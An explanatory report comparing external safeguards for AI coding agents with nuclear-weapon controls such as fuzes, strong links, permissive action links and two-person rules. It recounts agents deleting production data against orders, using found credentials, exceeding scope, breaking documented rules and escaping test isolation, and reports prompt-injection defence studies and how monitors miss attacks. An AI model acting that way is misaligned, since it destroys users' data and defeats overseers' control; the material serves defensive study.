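| `TRUNCATE customers` | Empty the table | Error: permission denied |
| `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN email` | Remove a column | Error: must be owner |
| `DROP TABLE customers` | Delete the table | Error: must be owner |
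| `GRANT UPDATE ON customers TO agent_frozen` | Give itself permission to write | Warning: no permission granted |

PostgreSQL also has a setting that makes a session read-only by default, but it is a poor way to enforce a freeze because the agent could switch it off from within the session. The agent cannot give its role new permissions in the same way.

The second credential that would undo the freeze is the owner's connection string, which contains the neondb_owner password. If the agent can read it in a configuration file or secrets store, it can log in as the owner, and every statement in the table will work. The administrator has to move the string out of the agent's reach and, if the agent has already had access, change the password. With a token for the hosting account, like the one at PocketOS, the agent could bypass PostgreSQL altogether.

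The freeze applies only to the agent, so the application, which has its own login, continues to record customers' orders. The agent can still edit the application's code, so a company that wants a full code freeze must also restrict access to the code repository and to publishing.

### Approval gates

An approval gate holds an action until a person or another program permits it. In most coding agents, the software that runs the tool calls enforces the gate. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code requires the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. If the user refuses, the action does not run, and the agent can propose something else.

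Codex always requires approval for an outside tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only. This rule doesn't catch a destructive tool whose maker left the label off. Users can also write rules that allow commands, forbid them or make Codex ask first, based on the commands' opening words. In Claude Code, similar rules that deny particular tools apply in every mode, including bypass mode.

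Human approval is often the weak point. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, and Anthropic published it while arguing for a replacement for the prompts. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they consider one substantial decision more carefully than a long series of small ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance.

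Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, which became the default on several plans in August 2026 and has since spread to others. A second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges to be destructive or to go beyond the request. Some of the rules around the classifier fail closed, so the software refuses an action if a review by Anthropic's server returns no verdict. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user. The classifier is itself a model, and Anthropic recommends that people review important production changes themselves.

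Approval gates also need to cover every route to the action they guard. Railway's dashboard already delayed the deletion of a storage volume by 48 hours, but the PocketOS agent used a programming interface without that delay. After the Kiro outage, AWS began requiring peer review for access to production.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

Backups do not block an agent's commands, but they let people reverse the results as long as the agent cannot destroy the copies.

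Replit keeps a continuous history of each production database, by default for seven days, and anyone with permission to edit the database can restore it to any second in that period. Users can also shorten the history to six hours or turn it off in the settings. Replit also offers daily snapshots on its paid plans. The rollback feature that restores an app's code and development database never changes the production database, so a mistaken rollback can't overwrite live records.

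Restoring can itself lose data. If an agent deletes records at noon and the company restores the 11:59 a.m. version that evening, it loses every order customers placed in between. Replit also warns that after restoring, a user can go back to an earlier moment but not forward again, so choosing the wrong time could lose more data.

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions now also covers requests made through its programming interface, and it covers a volume's backups. An agent can still request a deletion, but a person who notices within two days can cancel it. The delay doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites. denseflux, a Railway customer on a cheaper plan without database backups, lost data that Railway declined to restore.

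### The two incidents against the six controls

The verdicts below assume that each control was in place before the deletion. They are judgements, because nobody has rerun either incident with the controls added. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the PocketOS agent found the token in the company's codebase, which a sandbox would normally let it read.

| Control | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
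|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production | **Prevented.** The command would have damaged a development copy. | **Nothing.** PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the token also worked in production. |
| Planning-only mode | **Prevented**, if Lemkin had turned it on and it withheld write access. A mode that only instructed the model might have failed as the freeze did. | **Nothing**, in practice. The agent was doing routine work, and nobody had a reason to turn the mode on. |
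| Sandbox | **Nothing**, with ordinary settings. The agent needed the database for its work, so the sandbox would have allowed the connection. | **Prevented**, if it blocked Railway's address or made the token file unreadable. Limits on writing files would not have helped. |
| Scoped, short-lived credentials | **Prevented**, if the agent had a read-only database role during the freeze. A short lifetime alone would have done nothing. | **Prevented**, if the token worked only in staging or had expired. A current token for production could still have deleted the volume. |
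| Approval gate | **Prevented**, if the gate caught the command and Lemkin read the request before answering. | **Prevented**, if the gate covered requests to Railway's programming interface and a person refused. A gate on the dashboard alone would have done nothing. |
| Backups out of reach | **Limited.** The data survived, and Lemkin recovered it. | **Limited.** Railway restored the data within days. A 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS cancel the deletion itself. |

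## How well do outside controls hold up when tested?

The verdicts on Replit and PocketOS are based on reasoning about how each control works. Monitors that check an agent's tool calls have also been tested in experiments, mostly against prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or tool result that the agent will read. For example, an agent summarising a mailbox might read a message telling it to forward everything to a stranger.

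Researchers run the same tasks with and without the monitor and usually report two figures: the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the planted instruction took effect, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. The second figure is needed because a monitor could stop every attack by refusing every call. Many experiments use AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in which agents handle email, make payments and do similar work.

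### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work so that planted text cannot change the plan. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model processes the untrusted material but does not determine the next step. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks before each tool call whether that tool may receive the data.

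Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection, but estimates of the loss differ widely. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) summarizes results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested CaMeL with the model Qwen3-max. No attack succeeded, but completion fell from 66.3% to 43.1%, and on a sample of 200 cases the agent took about 13 times as long. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system. The choice of model probably matters too, since CaMeL needs a model that can plan a whole task as a program before it has seen the material.

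*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent's usual way of working and puts a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor blocks any tool call that no rule allows. Each rule specifies a tool and limits its arguments, which are the details the agent fills in, such as an email's recipient.

In their example, a user asks the agent to do whatever an email titled "TODOs for the week" requires. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permissions that nobody could have listed at the start, so a language model proposes new rules. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares them with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, the monitor adopts new rules P′ automatically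 only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. If a planted instruction causes the rule-writing model to allow mail to a stranger, the solver detects the wider permission and the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another test set, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained as useful as before, and that only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. They guarantee that permissions never widen without approval, but the protection this gives depends on the approver's judgment. Users can configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which would remove most of the protection. A model also writes the first set of rules, and the solver cannot check whether those rules match the request.

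### Limits on arguments and number of uses

Permission to use a tool can be far too broad. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, but text planted by an attacker tells the agent to send the money to a different account. The attacker's payment uses the same tool and amount, so a list of permitted tools would let it through.

ToolFence, the system built by Li and colleagues, therefore also fixes where each sensitive argument must come from, at what stage of the task the call may happen, and how many times. In this case the agent may pay BillPay once, and the monitor refuses a second payment or a payment to anyone else. A model that sees only the user's request and vetted tool descriptions writes these permissions in advance. If they omit a necessary step, another isolated model can grant permission for it.

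Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models. The table gives their results for Qwen3-max. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Test set and location of the planted text | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: material the agent reads | 21.2% / 66.3% | 0% / 43.1% | 0% / 64.3% |
| MCPTox: descriptions of tools | 38.1% / 67.2% | 12.3% / 44.4% | 6.1% / 65.4% |
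| ASB: tool results and stored memory | 40.2% / 71.5% | 10.4% / 45.3% | 4.2% / 67.2% |
| AgentLAB: several records in a long task | 76.3% / 62.4% | 35.2% / 40.1% | 29.4% / 61.1% |

Agents completed only slightly fewer tasks with ToolFence, but its protection depended heavily on the kind of attack. In AgentLAB, the attacker spreads the deception over several records, so the harmful step looks like a natural part of the task. Li and colleagues found that in these cases the model reviewing missing permissions sometimes approved overly broad ones.

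Li and colleagues also removed parts of ToolFence to see what each contributed, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the argument checks, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. In a separate test on recorded calls, checking only which tool was called let through about 89% of unauthorised calls. Adding the limits on source, stage and number of uses reduced this to 6% on AgentDojo's banking tasks and zero on ASB, without refusing any legitimate call. However, they had added out-of-turn and repeated calls to the sample, which the limits on stage and number of uses prevent, so the size of the drop partly reflects how they built the test.

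Five unauthorised calls still passed, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence correctly traced the number to the user but could not detect the user's mistake.

### What a verified monitor adds

A monitor can also contain programming errors. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote Agenra's core in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that important parts of it follow the rules. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates the rules and passes on the calls.

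In one set of trials, an agent had to send the public part of a confidential report, despite text planted to make it send the whole report. With no guard, the models Qwen and Hermes sent the report without authorisation in 15 and one of 20 attacked runs respectively. Agenra reduced both counts to zero, but so did a simpler hand-written guard. The trials therefore support outside checks in general, but do not show that verification improves on a careful hand-written check. The advantage of verification is that it gives assurance about untested cases.

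Neither guard helped the agent finish its task under attack. Without an attack, the agent delivered the report in all five runs under every arrangement. Under attack, Qwen completed the task in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without a guard. In trials on GitHub tasks with three configurations of newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials could not show a security benefit.

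### The untrusted-component study

Aljumaily and colleagues ran probably the clearest comparison of written instructions with outside enforcement. They wrote 13 tasks using 12 tools, including tools for email, files and industrial control settings, and gave them to two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested each combination of model and defence in 156 runs with planted instructions and 78 without. A separate program used the effects of the agent's calls to determine whether the attack had succeeded, and two of the researchers checked samples of its results by hand.

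The strictest monitor, called task-bound, allows only the calls and arguments that the user's request requires and restricts where confidential data may go.

| Defence | Smaller model: attacks carried out | Smaller model: tasks completed | Larger model: attacks carried out | Larger model: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
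| Marked untrusted text and a detector model | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Thorough argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |

The written warning had no significant effect on the smaller model, and the larger one still carried out more than half of the attacks. With the task-bound monitor in place, the smaller model still requested the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger in 84%, but few of these requests succeeded.

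Two of 156 attacks passed the monitor with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger. All 14 came from one task, in which the agent had to report the pressure in an industrial system and the planted text instructed it to write a false reading. The monitor allowed the call because the user had asked for the report, and rules about tools or recipients could not be used to check whether the reading was true.

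If the attack runs were evenly divided among the 13 tasks, each task had 12. The smaller model then falsified the report in two of its 12 runs and the larger model in all 12. For these attacks, the overall success rate was therefore

s = q / 13

where q is the chance that the model falsifies the report when told to. With q at 2/12, s is 1.3%. With q at 1, s is 7.7%, and it cannot go higher, however badly the model behaves. The monitor determines which actions are possible and so sets the ceiling. The model still determines how often a permitted action is misused, and here the more capable model misused it more often.

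How much an outside control lets through depends on which attacks the agent attempts. Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a completely compromised model that tries every attack available to it. The task-bound monitor then let something through in 23.1% of runs, equivalent to three of the 13 tasks, including false reports and permitted emails containing malicious links. The researchers scored harm by the tool used, not by what the agent wrote with it, so they gave these outcomes low scores. An engineer relying on a pressure report might rate a false reading as much more harmful.

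Some of the monitor's success comes from the test's design. The researchers used the same list of authorised actions to write the monitor's rules and to decide what counted as a violation, so the rules had none of the gaps that real rules have. The models were also small by 2026 standards.

With the larger model, the detector did better than the task-bound monitor, stopping every attack without reducing task completion. With the smaller model, it let 10% of attacks through and task completion fell to 37%. None of the attacks in these runs were adapted to the detector. Aljumaily and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent defences. A detector's success rate can change when the model or the attacker changes, while the monitor's list of permitted actions stays the same.

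Larger commercial models also misuse permitted calls. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked five DeepSeek and Claude configurations to prepare a product offer. A written policy restricted the use of the customer's age, gender, income and occupation, but a planted memo claimed that the offer required these details. The models included forbidden details in 40 of 90 restricted sessions. Under the most strongly worded policy, the DeepSeek models included none, but the Claude models still included some in 8 of 18 sessions. A monitor that checked only whether the agent may use the offer tool would have allowed all of these calls.

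### Do the results apply to an agent that breaks an order unprompted?

Nearly all of these tests involve hostile text planted in an agent's inputs, so their results apply only in part to cases like the one at Replit, where an agent broke a standing order unprompted.

A barrier that blocks attacks usually stops mistakes too. Aljumaily and colleagues' runs without planted text give some direct evidence of this. With no defence, the smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40% of these runs. With the task-bound monitor in place, no unauthorised calls took effect, and the agent completed more of its tasks because the monitor blocked its mistakes.

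Rules based on where data came from carry over less well. If CaMeL's planning model writes a step that deletes a table, the step contains no untrusted data, so the interpreter may allow it unless a separate rule forbids deletion. Progent has a similar weakness, because the model that drafts the first rules might allow deletion as necessary for the task.

The percentages are the least transferable results, because they depend on what the agent attempts. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested agents, with no attacker present, on tasks they could finish only by breaking a documented rule. In software designed to make them persist, the agents broke the rule 41.7% of the time when the user questioned the basis of each action, and 65.3% of the time when the user just delegated the work. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to revoke a security certificate without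 a particular official's approval. It revoked the certificate anyway after the software prompted it to continue for the fourth time. An agent this persistent is likely to look for another route when refused, so a monitor that covers only the obvious one may achieve little.

Tests can also miss such attempts. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents security-testing tasks whose goals lay outside their authorised scope. A mechanical check of the final result missed 331 of 558 runs in which an agent crossed the boundary. In 285 of those, the agent never got what it was after, often because its request failed or something blocked it. Anyone evaluating a monitor should count these attempts too, since the next one may take a route the monitor doesn't cover.

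The experiments are fairly good evidence that an outside check works for an order such as "do not write to this database", provided every write passes through the check. They are much weaker evidence for orders that depend on the agent's purpose or on whether what it writes is true.

### Rules that are missing or too tight

A monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written. Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency (ASD, 2026) described a case reported by ABC News in which an AI assistant was booking gym classes for its user. Without the user's approval, the assistant made changes to the booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The user had probably not thought to forbid these actions.

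The same thing happened with Agenra. Its original policy required the agent to send only public text, but didn't require that the text come from the report. In a replay of calls recorded during the trials, the verified monitor applied this policy correctly and therefore let through five calls that should have been stopped. With the missing rule added, the monitor rejected all five and still allowed all six legitimate ways to deliver the report.

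Aljumaily and colleagues simulated incomplete sets of rules by removing rules at random. When the model was compromised and every rule was present, harm averaged 0.69 on a ten-point scale. The average rose to 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present, and to 3.21 when the chance was 60%.

Sometimes a rule exists but the monitor lacks the information to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) considers well-meaning users whose requests break a company policy they have forgotten or never knew. For example, a user might ask an agent to share a folder that contains one restricted document. The user is allowed to share the folder and the agent is allowed to use the sharing tool, so the monitor needs the status of every document inside to detect the violation.

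Tighter rules block more legitimate work. When Li and colleagues removed ToolFence's way of granting permissions during a task, the attack success rate barely changed (4.8%), but task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% the agent achieved with no defence. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor that can only answer yes or no must either block some actions the user wanted or allow some the user didn't, because it can only estimate what the user wanted. Besides allowing or blocking an action, Kairos can hold an uncertain one while the agent continues on a provisional copy, much like the monitors that Ligatti and colleagues studied.

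Even loosening a rule can block legitimate work. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete item A once and item B once. The monitor tries the permissions in order, starting with the one for B. If somebody widens B's permission to cover either item and the agent then deletes A first, the monitor counts that deletion against the widened permission. Only A's permission is left, so the agent cannot delete B but can delete A again, which nobody intended. When the researchers altered a policy in 67 systematic ways, five of the changes allowed forbidden actions, 22 blocked useful work and two did both.

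Phone apps avoid much of this difficulty because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an app does a fixed set of jobs and its developer can choose the permissions once. For an agent, somebody has to set them again for each request. Writing the rules by hand is error-prone, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes of Progent, and a model that writes them may misread the request. Asking a person about every doubtful call leads to approval fatigue. When an agent controls machinery, rules can also draw on physical limits, and a monitor such as *ConfGuard* (2026) can check whether a requested value is physically plausible.

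A code freeze largely avoids the policy-writing problem, because its rule stays the same whatever the user asks for.

### Isolation beneath the monitor

Shi and colleagues check tool calls because all of an agent's outside effects pass through them. *Kairos* objects that a tool-call monitor can check only the actions an agent declares, so a sandbox or other isolation has to limit the rest.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents being tested had reached real outside systems from environments meant to be isolated. Companies therefore need to test the isolation itself and have other barriers in place in case it fails.

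Outside controls should not depend on one another. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a monitor backed by a human reviewer and by software that flagged any session in which the agent had read untrusted text. To save work, they had the reviewer check only the most serious calls unless the software had flagged the session. When the flagging failed completely, a compromised agent carried out severe actions in 7.7% of runs, compared with 1.7% when the reviewer checked a wider range of calls in every session.

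## How do arming controls, permissive action links and two-person rules stop a weapon from being used?

Weapon designers assume that any one safeguard may fail, so they place several between a command and an explosion and try to keep them independent. Arming controls mostly prevent accidents. Permissive action links (PALs) lock a nuclear weapon against people who hold it but aren't authorized to use it, and two-person rules limit what anyone can do alone.

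### Master switches and fuzes

Many combat aircraft have a master arm switch in the cockpit. While the switch is set to safe, pressing the trigger or the release button does not fire or drop a weapon. This protects against accidental presses but does not stop a pilot who decides to attack, because the pilot can turn the switch on.

The fuze, the device that sets off the explosive, adds more protection. It has to keep a shell or missile harmless in storage, on trucks and during loading, yet let it explode after firing. The US military's design standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316, and SAI Global's catalogue entry for the standard, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023), lists revision F as current.

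The standard requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming by itself. They must respond to different physical conditions, and at least one must respond to something that happens only after launch begins. Designers should also avoid relying on conditions the fuze might encounter before launch, such as bumps during road transport. In an artillery shell, for example, one feature can respond to the extreme acceleration in the gun barrel and the other to the shell's rapid spin. A shell that falls off a lorry is jolted but doesn't spin rapidly, so the second feature still prevents arming.

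Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly had one safety mechanism and tended to go off by accident, according to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a 2024 presentation for the National Defense Industrial Association. The requirement for two separate signs of launch began in the Second World War.

Two measurements of the same event do not count as two signs. Slides that NDIA released in 2011 give the example of velocity and acceleration, which a designer may not treat as different conditions. (A weapon gains speed by accelerating, so one normally comes with the other.) The slides' definition of independence covers sabotage as well as breakdown, so if someone defeats one feature, the other must still work.

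Electronic fuzes make independence harder to achieve because one faulty chip could control several features. According to 2012 NDIA slides previewing revision F, fuzes that do not draw all their firing energy from the launch itself need at least three breaks in the path that carries energy to the detonator, and at least two separate logic devices to control them. One break must work in a static mode, closing on a steady signal, and another in a dynamic mode, closing only on a changing signal. A component that has failed in the "on" position gives a steady signal, so it cannot close both.

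### Strong links and weak links

Nuclear weapons have to meet much stricter limits, which appear in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In a credible accident, such as a crash, fire or lightning strike, the limit is one in a million.

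The earliest American bombs were kept incomplete for safety. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes how the crew carried the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it on the way to the target. Crews could no longer do this once aircraft began carrying bombs under their wings, where nobody could reach them in flight. A motorised device inserted the capsule for a few years, but in 1957 the United States abandoned the method and began producing sealed weapons, whose safety depended on internal parts. Engineers of the time often assumed that an accident would disable the bomb, for instance because a fire would melt the right solder joints.

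Modern designs surround the parts essential to detonation with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity from lightning or a power surge. The only gateways through the barrier are devices called strong links, which stay closed through severe heat, shock and voltage. Each opens only when it receives its own distinctive pattern of pulses, which is very unlikely to occur naturally. The pattern generally has 24 steps, Elliott writes, and after a wrong step the link locks and accepts no further attempts.

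A weapon normally has two strong links of different construction. One opens on a signal that shows human intent, which a person has to enter from outside because the weapon cannot store it. The other opens when sensors detect the expected flight, which for a missile warhead is strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration. These sensors work much like the two-condition fuze and have the same limitation, because a missile launched by mistake still follows the expected flight.

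Weak links prevent detonation in accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. They are parts that the weapon needs to detonate, and designers choose ones that fail early, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. Designers try to put weak and strong links close together so that the same fire reaches both. The weak link then fails first, so the weapon can no longer detonate when the strong link gives way.

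Having two strong links makes the one-in-a-million limit achievable. Engineers have been confident that a single strong link isolates the warhead to better than one part in a thousand across a wide range of accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

(1/1,000) × (1/1,000) = 1/1,000,000

If one event can defeat both links with probability c, the total probability that both fail is roughly c plus one in a million. The one-in-a-million estimate is therefore only as reliable as the claim that c is negligible, which is why the links must have different patterns and different construction.

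There have been too few accidents to confirm probabilities this small. Elliott counts dozens of accidents with American nuclear weapons and no nuclear detonation, not even a partial one. But 30 accidents without a detonation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance per accident is below about 10%. Confidence in the design has to come from analysis and component tests. Some of the accidents were also severe. In 1961 a B-52 bomber crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single safeguard prevented a nuclear detonation after the accident defeated all the others in one of the bombs. In 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and the conventional explosives in two bombs went off, scattering plutonium over a farming village.

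A strong link is a safety device that protects against lightning, fire and faulty wiring. Its signal is usually not classified, because a secret code is needed only to stop a person who wants to use the weapon.

### Why the United States locked its weapons in Europe

The coded lock began as a way to control American weapons placed with allies. By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across the NATO countries, some on aircraft and missiles that allied forces operated. Members of a Congressional committee and their advisers toured the bases late that year. At one base they found an allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons and ready to take off. A foreign pilot was in the cockpit, and the visible American control over the weapons was a young sentry with a carbine.

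According to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, two of its consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, began looking into a "permissive link" in 1960. After the tour, its subcommittee recommended electronic devices to the President. President Kennedy ordered them on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*. The order covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

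In a memo, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out four possible aims for permissive action links, each harder to achieve than the one before. A link might stop a single "psychotic" from using a weapon, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it. Wiesner thought existing measures already went some way towards the first aim. He did not think the available equipment could fully achieve the fourth, which would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the link.

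Wiesner proposed two simple kinds of lock. Larger missiles and many bombs would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some other bombs would get a mechanical combination lock covering the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb could not work. He estimated that fitting all the locks would cost about $23 million and be completed in August 1964. The Joint Committee supported the idea but worried about putting devices into every weapon before anyone had experience of operating them. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the government's highest priority.

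Installation still took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. When two NATO members fought each other in 1974, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PAL. Installation took two more years, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

### What a PAL does

A permissive action link blocks the steps that prepare a weapon to detonate until someone enters the right code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, gives the purpose as to "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts while making authorised use easy. Delay is a sensible aim because a thief with enough time and skill might defeat almost any lock. Guards and recovery forces therefore remain part of the protection.

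The public record describes several generations of locks, though accounts differ on some details.

| Type | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Physically blocked a part or circuit; allowed unlimited attempts |
| Category A | Four digits (five in some accounts) | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads, opened with a portable device |
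| Category B | Four digits | Control from an aircraft cockpit; later versions limited the number of attempts |
| Category C | Six digits | Disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | Six digits, with several valid codes | One message could unlock a chosen group of weapons; other codes served for training or disabling |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Much longer code, otherwise similar to Category D |

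Limiting attempts did more for security than adding digits. Someone with unlimited tries at a four-digit lock can work through all 10,000 combinations. If a weapon has m valid codes of d digits and allows k attempts, the chance of guessing one is

p = km / 10ᵈ

One Category D switch had six six-digit unlock codes, any of which would allow arming. If it permitted ten attempts (an illustrative figure, since the real limit is not public), the chance of guessing a correct code would be 60 in a million, or 0.006%. Having six codes instead of one makes a correct guess six times as likely, but it allows weapons to be unlocked in groups. With twelve digits, the same calculation gives about six in a hundred billion. In Elliott's list of the 2005 stockpile, three versions of the B61 bomb carried by fighter aircraft had Category F locks, while the bombs for the B-2 bomber had Category D.

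A permissive action link (PAL) protects a weapon only if its code is kept elsewhere. The troops who guard, load and fly nuclear weapons normally receive the code only with permission to use the weapon, or shortly before. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) allows units to use PAL codes and controllers only when a proper authority directs it. If a recall message arrives, crews who can operate the lock from the cockpit must relock the weapon as soon as practical.

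So a PAL meets the condition of separation, which a master arm switch cannot. Even if the person at the controls is angry, deceived or mistaken, the weapon will not arm without the code. But this protection depends on where the code is kept, which the hardware does not determine. Wiesner told Kennedy that commanders could hold the numbers at any level and, in an emergency, release them to the American custodian in the field. The weapons would then be as ready for use as they had been without a lock, and the lock would add no control over them.

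NATO supplements the lock by dividing authority between two chains of command. Under the procedure in the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, an allied unit receives permission to carry out the mission through the NATO chain, and the American custodians receive permission to hand over the weapon through the American chain. The custodians may transfer the weapon only when valid orders have arrived through both.

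### Coded switches on aircraft and missiles

Another kind of coded control is in the aircraft or missile system rather than the warhead. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual calls the version for bombs and cruise missiles the Code Enable System. It calls the version for intercontinental missiles, which requires a code before launch, the Positive Enable System.

When B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before take-off because the B-1 had no means of unlocking them from the cockpit. A separate coded switch in the bomber still prevented the crew from using the weapons until an authorisation code arrived. The aircraft could therefore leave a base that was about to come under attack before anyone had authorised the use of its weapons.

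Today's B-52H must have a coded enable switch, loaded with its operational code, before anyone electrically connects its cruise missiles. When the bomber carries nuclear missiles on a flight other than a strike mission, the crew must disconnect the switch, and the permissive action link (PAL) must be locked.

The cockpit also has ordinary switches for unlocking and prearming the weapons. Crews keep these in the off or locked position with the cover down, a safety wire through it and a seal on the wire. The wire prevents accidental movement, but someone who means to move the switch can break it by hand. An inspector who later finds the seal broken knows that somebody may have touched the switch. On the B-2, the pilot and the mission commander each have a separate panel of consent switches.

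### The two-person rule

Safety rules for every American nuclear weapon require at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with it, with specific exceptions. The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022) requires both people to have passed the military's reliability screening, which examines their security record, health and personal conduct. They must also have had nuclear safety training, be assigned to the task, and know its safety requirements well enough to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure. If either person sees one, the rules require immediate steps to stop it.

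Because team members must understand the task, not every pair of people satisfies the two-person rule. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. A guard controlling entry to a restricted zone cannot count as the second person for someone working inside it. A visitor who doesn't qualify may enter only with a qualified pair, and these escorts must know enough about the task to recognise a wrong action.

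Watching can fail because people get tired and trust their colleagues, so the Air Force backs up the two-person rule with physical controls. One way to secure stored critical components is to put two locks on every entrance and ensure that no one person can open both. During some maintenance at missile control sites, technicians split a door's two combinations between them, and nobody may know both at any time.

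The division goes further for the Minuteman III, America's land-based intercontinental missile. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) forbid any individual, or any team that transports or installs codes, to have all the codes and devices needed to enable or launch a weapon. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes to the President and the launch crews.

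Two officers are on duty in each underground launch control centre, and both must confirm that an order is genuine before starting an enable or launch command. Launching requires two keys, which *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, describes as too far apart for one person to turn in the short time allowed. One officer may sleep during the shift while the authentication materials are locked in their container, which provides part of the protection that a second alert officer would. Both must be awake whenever the container is unlocked with the materials inside or the centre's heavy blast door is not secured.

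Other control centres provide a further check. At least two centres in a squadron must normally be able to monitor each missile and inhibit its launch. If a crew sees signs of an unauthorised launch command, it must immediately begin the procedure to stop it. A command from only one centre starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives the others time to notice and cancel. This appears to be a compromise, since a lone surviving centre could still carry out a valid order after the delay, but a rogue crew would succeed only if no other centre cancelled its command in time.

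A two-person rule protects against one person's breakdown, malice or slip, but it does not help if both people agree to break it or make the same mistake. It therefore gives much less protection against errors that both have reason to make. For example, a forged order that looked genuine to one officer would probably look genuine to the other.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. People who work on nuclear safety call this the always/never problem, because measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet.

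The conflict shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose that a weapon has n locks in series, that each fails to open for an authorised user with probability f, and that each fails to stop an unauthorised one with probability u. If the failures are independent, then

chance that the weapon unlocks when authorised = (1 − f)ⁿ

chance that an unauthorised attempt gets through = uⁿ

Extra locks are worth adding if f is one in 1,000 and u is one in 100. Going from one lock to three then cuts the chance of unauthorised use from one in 100 to one in a million, and raises the chance that the weapon fails to work for an authorised user from one in 1,000 to about three in 1,000.

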